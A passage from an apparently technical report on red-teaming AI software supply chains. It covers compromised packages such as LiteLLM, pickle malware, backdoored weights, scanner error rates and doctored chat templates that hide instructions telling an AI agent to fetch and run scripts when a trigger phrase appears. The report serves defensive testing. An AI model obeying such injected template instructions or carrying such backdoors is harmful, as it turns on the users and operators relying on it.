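Buyers receive similar guidance. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* is meant to help them tell serious testing from "jailbreak-only" offerings. Help Net Security's summary of the guide, *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, gives jailbreak success, guardrail bypass, hallucination frequency and the severity of leaks as example metrics for simple systems, and includes unsafe tool calls for agents. All of these measure a running system. usd's *OWASP "Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0"* (2026) criticises the guide for leaving out the surrounding infrastructure, though usd sells security tests and has an interest in a wider scope.

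Price may reinforce the habit. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* puts basic automated testing at $25,000 and a full-stack assessment at up to $200,000. Cause and effect are hard to separate, since buyers may ask for jailbreak rates only because the cheaper tools report them.

### The argument for testing the whole lifecycle

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, attribute the gap to a narrow idea of red-teaming. They trace the practice from Prussian war games through Cold War simulations to the teams that tested classified American computer systems in the 1980s. On their account, red-teaming began as a way to challenge a plan's assumptions and find its blind spots. Many AI companies instead test systems they have already built, when it is too late to question the decisions that shaped them.

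One proposal is to red-team at two levels. The micro level is the model, where most current work takes place. The macro level covers seven stages of a system's life: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

Several of these stages involve the supply chain. During design, the red team considers the consequences of choosing particular third-party components. At the data stage, it considers poisoned examples and reliance on outside sources. During development, it covers compromised libraries and attacks on development tools, which can compromise an entire pipeline. At deployment, it examines how model files and updates reach the system.

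At the insurance company, macro-level red-teaming would begin before the engineer downloaded anything. The team might ask why the gateway has to store the access keys. If the company then moved the keys elsewhere, a malicious gateway update would have less to steal. Testing the finished assistant with prompts would not have suggested this change. Majumdar and colleagues also want teams at different levels to share their findings. If the macro-level team learned that anyone could edit the fine-tuning dataset, the people testing the model would know to look for backdoors.

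The paper argues convincingly for where testing should happen but says little about how to do it. It lists risks and questions for each stage but no tests that a system could pass or fail, and it reports no trial of the framework. It acknowledges that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to AI systems, which behave probabilistically, and that the tooling and automation for its proposal still need to be developed. The framework is also very broad, covering bias, users' overreliance on AI and the disposal of old data, so a small team could follow it faithfully and spend almost no time on packages.

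*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) offers a more modest remedy, which is answering a set of questions about each red-teaming exercise, including which version of which artifact the team will test, at what stage of the lifecycle, against what threat and with what access. The answers would make it harder to present a test of the finished assistant as a test of the supply chain, though they would not extend the testing itself.

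### Whether conventional security testing is enough

Some people agree that companies should test their supply chains but think conventional security staff should do it. Packages, build servers and passwords are ordinary computing, and there are established ways to test them. Two participants in the user study *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) said companies could avoid attacks through basic security hygiene.

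Microsoft recommends traditional security practices and malware scanning as the first line of defence against malicious code, but treats poisoned weights as a separate challenge because the model has learned the harmful behaviour.

Applied to the eight threats in the insurance company's matrix, the conventional-security argument holds for about half.

| Threat | Does conventional testing cover it? | What remains |
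|---|---|---|
| Malicious update to a gateway dependency | Yes | Nothing specific to AI |
| Code added in the build pipeline | Yes | Nothing specific to AI |
| Image overwritten in the container registry | Yes | Nothing specific to AI |
| Code that runs when the model file loads | Mostly | The scanner must understand model formats such as pickle |
| New version uploaded from a stolen hub account | Partly | The company can't test the publisher's account, only what it downloads |
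| Doctored chat template | Partly | Someone has to judge how the template's text will affect the model |
| Poisoned examples in the public dataset | Very little | File checks miss harmful examples added before release |
| Backdoor in the downloaded weights | Very little | There is no malicious code to find |

Even when conventional testing could cover a threat, someone has to run the test. The pipeline and registry rows in the company's matrix are blank, although methods for testing both exist.

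Sinha and colleagues favour combining the two kinds of red team. They argue that an attacker takes the easiest route, whether it goes through a model or a server, and that components that are secure on their own can still be vulnerable in combination. They also describe the opposing view, that AI differs so much from other software that forcing its red-teaming to follow cybersecurity practice would hold it back. Neither side offers a trial that compares combined teams with separate ones.

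The insurance company could sensibly have its security staff test the package, pipeline and registry, and have people who understand training test the dataset and weights. Testing the template and the model file requires both groups.

Tests that follow a tampered item through the whole pipeline also need both the machine-learning staff and the security staff. If someone swapped the model between fine-tuning and packaging, the machine-learning staff would already have approved the fine-tuned version, and the security staff would find a valid signature on the container image because the pipeline signed it after the swap.

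## Testing software dependencies and the build pipeline

LiteLLM is a close real counterpart to the insurance company's gateway. It is open source and gives programs one interface to many language models, and it often has access to the keys for all of them. Attackers published malicious versions of it in March and October 2026, by different routes. Both attacks are documented well enough to work out which checks would have stopped them.

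### From Trivy to LiteLLM, March 2026

The March attack began in Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known vulnerabilities, which many projects run in their build pipelines. Trivy's pipeline used GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs, and one job had a trigger called pull_request_target. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* explains that this trigger runs code from a pull request (a change that anyone can propose) with the repository's privileges, including access to its secrets. According to the security vendor SOCRadar, an attacker used the trigger in late February to get a privileged access token.

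Aqua disclosed a breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the company's explanation that the replacement took a few days, during which the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new secrets.

On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that the group also took over 75 of the 76 version tags of the GitHub Action that runs Trivy. A tag is a label that its owner can move from one version of the code to another. Any project that referenced the Action by one of those tags would get the malicious version at its next build, even if nothing in the project had changed.

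LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the company believes the compromise came through Trivy, which it ran in its pipeline. According to the security firm Forcepoint, as reported by SiliconANGLE (2026), the poisoned scanner searched the build machine's memory and sent the attackers the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, the Python Package Index. Most Python programmers install their packages from PyPI.

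That token let the attackers skip the pipeline and upload two versions directly to PyPI on 24 March, 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later. Both versions stole cloud credentials, SSH keys and database passwords. The code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM, while 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts.

A bug exposed the malware, which might otherwise have gone undetected for longer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how the malware's startup file launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file again, until one researcher's computer ran out of memory and he looked for the cause.

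PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine of the malicious LiteLLM versions at 2 hours 32 minutes. LiteLLM gives a figure of about 40 minutes, but PyPI runs the servers and received its first user report only after 79 minutes. Users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI compares this with the roughly 258,000 installs expected over the same period at LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 per minute, which suggests that 40–50% of installs took whatever version was newest. The estimate assumes an average rate for that time of day, and the download count doesn't show how many users were affected, because one busy build server can account for hundreds of downloads.

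The poisoned Trivy also stole credentials, as Snyk notes, so other projects that ran it could have lost theirs up to five days before the malicious LiteLLM versions appeared.

### Checks that would have broken the March chain

| Step | What would have stopped it | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider's code runs with Trivy's secrets | Removing the unsafe trigger | A program that checks workflow files for unsafe settings |
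| The attacker keeps access after Aqua changes its credentials | Revoking every old credential at once | Trying each old credential to confirm that it fails |
| Trivy's version tags lead to malicious code | Pinning the Action to a fixed commit and the scanner to a hash | Comparing each tag with the commit recorded earlier |
| The poisoned scanner reads the publishing token | Scanning in a job that has no access to the token | Monitoring the build machine's outgoing connections |
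| The attackers upload straight to PyPI | Accepting releases only from the project's pipeline | An alert for any release without a matching pipeline run |
| Users install the new version | A lock file with hashes, or a waiting period | Looking for new startup files and unexpected connections |

Aqua would have had to make the first two checks and LiteLLM the next three. The insurance company controls only the last, but there is good evidence that this check works. LiteLLM says its official Docker image was unaffected because its build installs fixed versions of its dependencies.

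Pinning Trivy is more complicated than the table suggests. Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* says that LiteLLM's pipeline ran the scanner without pinning its version. Pinning only the Action might not have been enough, because an Action pinned to a fixed commit can still download the latest version of the program it runs.

PyPI recommends replacing stored publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, which gives the pipeline a short-lived token for each release. A stolen token soon expires, but malicious code inside the publishing job could still use it before then, so the scanner has to run in a different job.

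### The October compromise

LiteLLM made many of these changes after March. According to *LiteLLM*, an article in the German trade publication IT-Administrator, the project moved to Trusted Publishers, signed its container images and limited publishing to one account tied to a laptop in the office. Yet on 21 October, in LiteLLM's words, its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

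Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a master key that the company had published by mistake. According to the Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026), on 27 May somebody committed a configuration file to a public repository that contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked this one.

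On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform, where agents filed pull requests with a GitHub token that belonged to the organisation's owner and gave access to every repository. The attacker then ran build jobs that leaked secrets and obtained the tokens of two more engineers. At the start of the week of 21 October, LiteLLM relaxed its rule about the office laptop so that any one engineer could trigger a release and any other could approve it. With three stolen identities, the attacker could do both.

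The attacker also changed the pipeline to build from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm. The real repository, BerriAI/litellm, has no hyphen. The pipeline therefore produced a properly signed package from the wrong source.

Early press reports blamed a recently patched vulnerability and tokens left in log files. On 23 October, LiteLLM withdrew parts of its early account, so reports from the first two days are unreliable about how the attacker got in.

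Trying the leaked key would have taken very little effort and prevented all this. The key still worked for 136 days after the team had spotted the leak. Comparing the package with the public source code would have revealed the attack, because IT-Administrator reports that the official source for 1.107.0 contained no malware. Checking the build record would also have revealed it. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that Socket's researchers found the lookalike repository there. Checking the signature would not have helped, since the pipeline signed the malicious release as usual.

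The official Docker image, which was safe in March, was one of the ways the malware spread in October. The tags "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to the malicious image for more than two and a half hours. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the package was available on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes and that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach, so a company that reviews its alerts once a day would have been too late.

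### Two earlier cases

In December 2022 an attacker got malicious code into installations of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, without having to break into PyTorch's systems. The attacker uploaded a package called torchtriton to the public package index PyPI. PyTorch had a dependency of the same name on its own package server, and the installer preferred the public copy. For about five days, people who installed PyTorch's nightly test version through pip on Linux also got a program that stole files.

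In December 2024, attackers hid commands in the branch name of a pull request to Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, and the package's pipeline ran them. The resulting releases secretly mined cryptocurrency. After the project removed those releases, the attackers published two more using an old PyPI token that the project had left active. A similar oversight later hurt both Aqua and LiteLLM.

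### What dependency scanners detect

A dependency scanner reads a project's list of packages and version numbers and looks up each package in a database of published advisories. It reports a match if an advisory covers the installed version. GitLab says its product verifies that dependencies "contain no disclosed vulnerabilities".

That check is useful for accidental flaws, which often sit in a package for years before anyone reports them. It can't detect a package that turned malicious an hour ago, because no advisory exists yet. Schaumann (2026) circulated the advisory for the March releases on a security mailing list, in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, on 25 March, more than 24 hours after PyPI had quarantined them. A scanner with that advisory can show the insurance company that it installed the malware and needs to replace its credentials, but it can't prevent the installation.

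Detecting new malware requires examining the package itself. A detector can look for code that runs at startup, encoded payloads, connections to unfamiliar servers, or differences between the package and its public source, but legitimate packages can contain these too. PyPI gains 700 to 800 new projects a day, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones would raise seven or eight false alarms a day, not counting updates to existing projects. According to PyPI, most malware arrives in newly created packages, but a detector that relied on a package being new or obscure would have been unlikely to flag LiteLLM, an established and widely used package.

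People still do much of the work of detecting malicious releases. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March releases. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx, another package that TeamPCP's campaign reached, after reports from trusted researchers, but its total exposure was longer, at 3 hours 42 minutes. This automation shortens only the last stage of the response, after somebody has noticed the malicious release.

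Accidental flaws are a large problem in AI software. For *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected 4,157 reports on popular open-source projects for building or running language models. After removing duplicate, older and irrelevant reports, they had 529 vulnerabilities in 77 projects. Two researchers classified each vulnerability by hand.

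Of the 529 flaws, 50.3% were in the application layer, which includes gateways and user interfaces, and 42.7% were in the software that trains, runs and manages models. Only 98 (18.5%) were specific to language models, such as unsafe loading of model files. The rest were familiar faults like missing access controls, which supports the view that conventional security staff can do much of the testing.

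The proportions reflect where people have looked for flaws more than where the flaws are. Two-thirds of the final set (348 of 529) came from huntr, a site that pays researchers for finding bugs, so projects on its list are bound to dominate.

Wang and Zhao's team also examined 63,243 publicly accessible language-model services and found that 45.6% had at least one known, remotely exploitable flaw. Three popular projects and a few others made up over 90% of the vulnerable services, and services exposed to the public are probably worse maintained than most. Still, the figure complicates the lesson of LiteLLM, because companies that delay updates to avoid malicious releases also keep flaws that attackers already know about.

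### Offensive tests of build systems

Security researchers have attacked AI build systems with permission, or reported what they found before anyone could misuse it. The best-known demonstration began in 2023, when Adnan Khan and John Stawinski noticed that PyTorch ran some build jobs on its own permanent machines and required approval only for new contributors. They fixed a typo in the project's files, which made them past contributors, and their next pull request ran their own code on one of the machines. From there they reached credentials that would have let them tamper with PyTorch's releases, and they reported the problem to Meta.

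IBM's offensive security team, X-Force Red, has studied the cloud platforms on which companies train and store models. The team published a toolkit called MLOKit, which uses stolen credentials and a platform's ordinary functions to list and copy datasets and models. The team also covered ways to replace a stored model with a poisoned one.

Both projects were largely manual. People chose the targets, worked out how to get from one system to the next, and decided how far they could safely go. Software can search thousands of repositories for risky build settings, and JFrog says its AI research bot found flaws with the same pattern as Trivy's in other open-source projects. MLOKit automates single actions once an operator has credentials. But it would be hard for a fixed test script to come up with a trick like fixing a typing error to gain a contributor's privileges, even though the trick is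 easy to repeat.

### A test for the insurance company

The insurance company needs much less skill than this to test its own packages and pipeline, because it already has access. The work has three parts.

The engineer pins every package, including the dependencies of dependencies, by listing its exact version and hash in a lock file. The hash is a short string computed from the package's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the package. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" records versions without hashes, so its output is not a lock file.

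To test the lock file, she changes one byte of a package on a test server and runs the build, which should stop. She should also look for anything the lock file doesn't cover, which usually includes the container's base image, the build tools and the security scanner. The March attack came in through the scanner.

Suppose she skipped all this and the company built its image once a day, at a random time, with the newest LiteLLM. The chance that a build would fall in the 152 minutes before PyPI quarantined the March versions would be 152 ÷ 1,440, or about 11%. If the company built every hour, at least one build would be certain to fall in that window.

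Pinning fails if somebody updates the lock file while a malicious release is available, because the new hash will match the malicious package. PyPI suggests a waiting period, such as three days, before an installer accepts a new version. That is far longer than the few hours the malicious LiteLLM and telnyx releases were available, but malware that stays up longer than the wait, as the fake torchtriton did, will still get through. Two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the wait for security fixes by default. This is sensible, given how many services run with known flaws, but the company should therefore test that route too.

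**Build permissions and secrets.** She records what can start each automated job, which secrets it can read, and who can approve its result. PyPI recommends Zizmor, a free program that finds unsafe settings in GitHub workflows. She can then put a fake credential where the publishing token is stored and add a harmless step to the scanning job that tries to read it. If the step succeeds, a poisoned scanner could read the real token. She also tries every credential the company believes it has revoked.

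A program that reads workflow files will miss anything set or stored elsewhere. It would not have detected a LiteLLM owner's token inside an agent platform, or a change to the release rule a few days before the attack. The check covers only the day it runs, so the company should repeat it whenever someone changes a permission, even temporarily.

**Publish a harmless marker package.** This is the fake update described at the start, and it tests whether the other precautions work together.

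1. Copy one of the gateway's dependencies to a private package mirror, a server that holds the company's own copies of public packages. Give the copy a higher version number and add a line that writes a local record and sends the security team a message.
2. Install the marker deliberately on an isolated machine, to confirm that both the record and the message appear.
3. Run the normal build, with its normal settings, and see which version it installs.
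4. Let the usual update process find the new version. See whether the waiting period holds it back, and whether the reviewer approves it.
5. Repeat with the line in a Python startup file, as in LiteLLM 1.82.8, and with a package that shares its name with an internal one, as in the PyTorch case.
6. Delete every copy and rebuild from clean packages.

Step 4 matters most for a company that pins its packages. The company's normal build will ignore the marker, but that proves only that the lock file works between updates, and attackers can wait for the next update.

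If no message arrives, the pipeline may have rejected the marker, installed it without running it, or run it behind a firewall that blocked the message. The local record distinguishes the last case from the other two, and the build log shows whether the package was installed. If the mirror does not pass on upload dates, the waiting period may work differently than it would on PyPI. Because the marker does nothing suspicious apart from sending one message, a malware detector may rightly ignore it. The exercise therefore measures whether an unknown update gets in, but it is weak evidence of whether a detector would recognise real malware.

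### Agent skills and tool servers

AI agents add another kind of dependency. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent reads to do a particular task. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as searching a database. People share both publicly, much as they share packages. The insurance assistant uses neither, but the engineer may well write its code with an agent that uses them, and that agent can probably read her credentials.

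In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an automated scanner to analyse 31,132 skills from two public marketplaces. The scanner found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, and patterns that strongly suggested malicious intent in 5.2%. In the team's own evaluation, about 13% of the scanner's flags were wrong, and it missed about 17% of the vulnerable skills. Most of the flagged skills were probably careless work rather than attacks.

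The procedure for packages only partly works for agent skills. The engineer can hash a skill's folder and add a marker script to see whether her agent runs it. But plain sentences in a skill can be as dangerous as code, since an agent may follow an instruction to send a file somewhere, and a package scanner has no rule for detecting that. The agent may also follow a marker instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, so she has to repeat the test.

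Tool servers that run on someone else's machine are even harder to test. The engineer can record a server's descriptions of its functions and raise an alarm if they change. But she can't hash the program behind them, and its owner can replace it at any time without publishing a new version.

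## Checking model files before loading them

The lock file that protects the gateway's packages usually doesn't cover the model. The engineer downloads the model from the hub as a separate set of files, some of which can run code or change the assistant's input. She has to check these files before any program opens them, because some attacks finish by the time the model has loaded.

### What each part of a model file can do

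The best-known danger is the pickle, a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild a saved object. Some instructions make Python import a function and call it. Ordinary models need this, for example to rebuild a block of weights. But an attacker can name a different function, such as one that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it as soon as a program loads the file.

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained a pickle in March 2025. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes how attackers use pickles in malicious PyTorch files on Hugging Face, which run system commands when a program loads them.

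Some repositories also include ordinary Python code, usually because the standard software doesn't support the model's unusual design. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on an option called "trust_remote_code". The option applies to whatever code the repository contains at the time, so a user who doesn't also fix the version is approving future changes unseen. Canary, a free auditing program, can read the bundled Python without running it, according to PyPI's *c4nary*.

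The chat template is also a program, written in a language called Jinja2, and the software that serves the model runs it before every reply. JFrog reports that versions of llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72 ran templates without a sandbox, so a template could take over the whole machine. It also reports that later versions, and other programs such as Ollama, do not let a template run arbitrary code.

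An attacker can do a lot of harm without escaping the sandbox. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a template that adds a hidden instruction to the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. The hidden instruction works like a backdoor in the weights, with a trigger, but the attacker only has to edit text, not train a model.

An attacker can also hide a whole program at the end of a GGUF model file. GGUF is a popular format that keeps a model's weights, settings and chat template in a single file, mostly for running compressed models on ordinary computers. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, a report for the security project malspark, Düzgün (2026) explains that the start of the file lists where each block of weights lies. Serving programs read those blocks and ignore everything after the last one, so a model with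 a program attached still loads and answers as usual. The attached program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds only weights and a description of their layout, so loading it doesn't call functions chosen by the publisher. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed weights fill it exactly, so a program can't be attached to it.

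But safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The chat template is in a separate text file, and a repository can still include Python code or scripts. Many publishers keep an old pickle copy of the model next to the safetensors version, and a program with the wrong settings may load that copy instead. The format also can't show whether the weights contain a backdoor. *Mind the Gap* describes a kind that appears only after somebody compresses the model to GGUF.

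The insurance company should therefore choose safetensors where it can, and treat the rest of the repository as unchecked.

### Denylists, allowlists and sandboxes

A denylist scanner reads a pickle without running it, lists the functions the pickle would call, and flags the file if any are on a list of dangerous functions. Picklescan, which Hugging Face uses on its hub, and ModelScan both work this way. Such a list can never be complete, because Python's libraries contain a huge number of functions, and some that look harmless can call dangerous ones indirectly. Researchers have built PickleCloak, a program that searches for functions the scanners have missed.

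Scanners can also fail to read a file properly. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models whose pickles were deliberately damaged partway through. Python ran the harmful functions before it reached the damage. Picklescan showed an error but didn't warn about those functions. Judging by screenshots of the repositories, the models had been on the hub for more than eight months. Hugging Face removed them and improved the scanner. The engineer can guard against similar flaws by treating a scanner error as a failed check.

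An allowlist loader opens the pickle but lets it call only approved functions, and stops if it tries to call any other. It can therefore block attacks that nobody has identified yet, but it also refuses harmless models that need a function outside the list. PyTorch has used such a loader, the weights-only unpickler, by default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickles, and 15.4% had at least one model that this loader would refuse.

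Library developers don't want their users to see the loader refuse a file, so some turn the protection off. The flair library, which processes text, does this to load its own models. Hugging Face's scanner marks one of these models, which has more than a million downloads, as suspicious, but Kellas and colleagues reviewed it by hand and found it harmless.

PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, tries to avoid this by making a separate allowlist for each library. It reads the library's source code to work out which functions its models need. This took a median of 14 seconds per library. PickleBall relies on the library itself being trustworthy.

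Sandboxed loading means opening the model on an isolated machine that stores no passwords and has no connection to the company's network. The tester can also record what the model file does there. *Malicious ML Model Report* describes a harmful model on Hugging Face that a researcher found in May 2026 by monitoring it as it ran.

Monitoring can also miss malicious code, which may wait before acting or do nothing if it detects a sandbox. But the isolation still limits the damage. If the engineer needs a model that exists only as a pickle, she can load it in the sandbox, save the weights as safetensors, and take out only the new file. Malicious code could alter the weights during the conversion, but the weights came from the same untrusted publisher anyway.

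### How often the tools are wrong

Kellas and colleagues compared four tools on 84 malicious and 252 harmless pickle models. For the two loaders, a false positive is a harmless model that failed to load or work correctly.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, reads the file | 9 (10.7%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, watches the file load | 40 (47.6%) | 0 |
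| PyTorch's weights-only unpickler | Allowlist | 0 | 95 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | Allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 (20.2%) |

Five of the nine models that ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its denylist. Three others loaded another payload while running, and the last one made the scanner stop reading too early. ModelTracer did worse because it checked for only four kinds of system activity. It missed malicious models that just read or wrote files, since monitoring a running model catches only the activity the tool checks for.

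The miss rates probably understate how often the tools would miss new attacks. Of the 84 malicious models, 82 came from collections that earlier scanners had found on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past scanners. A malicious model that no scanner has ever caught could not be in the sample. A tool that caught all 84 may also miss other malicious models. Even if the sample were random, a tool that missed 3.5% of malicious models would have about a 5% chance of catching all 84.

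The false-positive rates vary widely by library. PyTorch's loader has an overall rate of 37.7%, but it refused every model from four of the 16 libraries in the test and none from the other twelve. Whether it accepts the engineer's model therefore depends almost entirely on the library, and she can find out in a minute. PickleBall's failures are also concentrated, with 44 of the 51 coming from two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. It failed on 7 of the 189 models from the other libraries, or about 4%.

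Kellas and colleagues developed PickleBall, one of the four tools, and edited the source code of five libraries by hand so that PickleBall could analyse them. They used Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, to trace which functions the models called, but they did not measure its error rate.

An allowlist loader is the better first choice for pickle files, with a scanner as a second check. Neither covers chat templates or bundled scripts, which attackers used in the best-documented cases of 2026.

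### The fake Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text so that companies can remove it. Within weeks somebody published a copy called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the copy reused OpenAI's description almost word for word and included a script, loader.py, that downloaded and ran password-stealing software on Windows computers.

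The Hacker News (2026) reports that the page had instructions for users to run the script, or a batch file called start.bat, themselves. The attack did not depend on pickle or any flaw in a model format, so neither a pickle scanner nor converting the weights to safetensors would have stopped it.

The repository reached the hub's list of trending models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports more than 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and quotes HiddenLayer as calling these figures "almost certainly artificially inflated". The real number of victims is therefore unknown, and popularity on a hub is poor evidence that a model is safe. Checking the account name would have exposed the copy, because OpenAI publishes under "openai". A rule that the company downloads only weights, settings and tokenizer files, and never scripts, would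 also have exposed it.

### Doctored templates, in the laboratory and on the hub

Pillar Security, a company that tests AI systems, publicly described poisoned GGUF templates in July 2025. It also warned that a repository can display a clean template on its web page while the downloaded file contains a different one. The engineer therefore has to read the template in the file she downloaded.

The company's researchers followed this in 2026 by testing 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run a model and return its replies. According to Düzgün's summary, the study included triggers that lay dormant until a phrase appeared, and attacks that took over an agent's use of tools. Promptfoo lists llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang among the affected engines. Because the attack works through a normal feature of all these programs, switching to another engine is unlikely to help.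 The doctored files also passed Hugging Face's standard security checks, according to NeuralTrust, another security vendor.

Pillar Security argues that the obstacle to catching these attacks is practical rather than technical, since anyone who reads a template can see the added conditions. It also tested a defence that combined a stricter template, which marked the user's text as untrusted, with a safety-minded system prompt. This raised the rate at which seven models refused jailbreaks by 12.5% on average, but the test changed both at once, so the result doesn't show how much the template contributed.

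Real attacks followed in November 2026. On 26 November, malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts.

The first account, Mir2k, published two "uncensored" models, versions with the safety training weakened. Each file had a Windows trojan (a program that gives an attacker control of the computer) attached after the weights. The templates were clean when the files first appeared on 22 and 24 November. On 26 November, Mir2k replaced them with templates that made the model begin every answer with a command. If the user copied and ran that command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

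Because of this delay, anyone who checked only the template on 24 November would have passed both models, while a check for data after the weights would have failed them. Pinning that version would have kept the clean template, but the trojan would still have been in the file.

The second account, timdedid, published three identical models with no program attached. When the user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction for an AI agent to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

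Customers of an insurance company often type "What is". The insurance assistant has no tool for running commands, so this instruction would have failed, but a similar template could include one to send customers to a fake payment page. A prompt-based red-teaming tool would almost certainly set off such a common trigger, but it would report the attack only if its success check classified the fake page as harmful.

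ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) says that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files. The files' size may be one reason. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, the platform scans only files under 2 GB for viruses, and many language models are larger.

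By 27 November users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Downloading or loading the files did no harm by itself, although Düzgün's headline calls these downloads "victims". Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but on that day KIberblick found that Ollama's model library still offered a file with the same hash as one of the malicious models. A company that relies on a hub to remove malicious files also has to know which hubs its staff use.

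Hugging Face removed the models, but it may not regard templates as a security flaw. When Pillar Security reported the problem in June 2025, neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, classed it as a direct vulnerability, according to TechIntelPro. Their position is defensible because templates are meant to add text to the conversation, and no technical rule separates a helpful addition from a harmful one. But it leaves most of the checking to whoever downloads the file.

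### Why most alerts would be false

Malspark's scan covered 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup. Suppose a hub ran an automatic scanner over the same collection. If the scanner caught all five malicious models and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the clean ones, it would raise about 572 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts would be real.

The general formula is useful for other cases. If π is the share of items that are malicious, *s* the share of malicious items that the scanner catches, and *f* its false-positive rate, then

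share of alerts that are real = π*s* ÷ (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*).

Here π is 5 ÷ 572,184, or about one in 114,000. With *s* at 1 and *f* at 0.001, only 0.87% of alerts are real, or about one in 115. For half the alerts to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one clean template in 114,000. The assumed false-positive rate of 0.1% is already optimistic. At 6.3%, ModelScan's false-positive rate on pickles, a template scanner would raise about 36,000 false alarms.

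A second check on the flagged templates changes the figure greatly if its mistakes are independent of the first scanner's. The table assumes that both checks catch all five malicious models.

| Second check | False alarms left | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 572 | 0.9% |
| Independent, wrongly flags 10% | 57 | 8% |
| Independent, wrongly flags 1% | 5.7 | 47% |
| Independent, wrongly flags 0.1% | 0.6 | 90% |
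| Repeats half of the first scanner's mistakes | 286 | 1.7% |

The last row is the likely result of buying two similar scanners. If both look for templates that react to particular words, both will flag the same harmless template that has a good reason to react to them. Comparing the template with the one published by the model's original developer is a more independent check, because it doesn't depend on how the template's code looks. Requiring two alarms also means catching fewer malicious templates. If each check independently catches 90% of them, the pair catches 81%, or about four of the five.

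Removing duplicates may help even more. Pillar Security counted over 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026 but only about 2,600 distinct templates, because most publishers copy a standard one. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, 2,600 templates would produce two or three false alarms, few enough for a person to review. Malspark's collection is larger and covers more formats, so it probably contains more distinct templates, but removing duplicates should still greatly reduce the number of false alarms.

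The figure of five is uncertain. *Canary* reports an audit of 185,000 GGUF models, with more than 130,000 templates, that found 24 malicious templates and no false positives. Twenty of them tried to run code and four changed the model's behaviour. That is about one template in 5,400, more than twenty times malspark's rate. The two projects may have scanned at different times or used different counting rules, for instance for researchers' harmless demonstrations. The claim of no false positives comes from the project itself and depends on who decided which templates were malicious. At Canary's rate, about 16% of the alerts from the scanner with 0.1% false positives would be correct.

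The insurance company has a much easier job than the hub. If it checks 20 models a year, a scanner with a 0.1% false-positive rate will raise a false alarm about once in 50 years. An alert may still be more likely to be false than true, but alerts will be rare enough for the engineer to read the template every time. She should also adjust for the source, because the hub-wide rate of one in 114,000 is a poor guide to the risk of an "uncensored" model from an account opened last week.

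### An intake procedure for the insurance company

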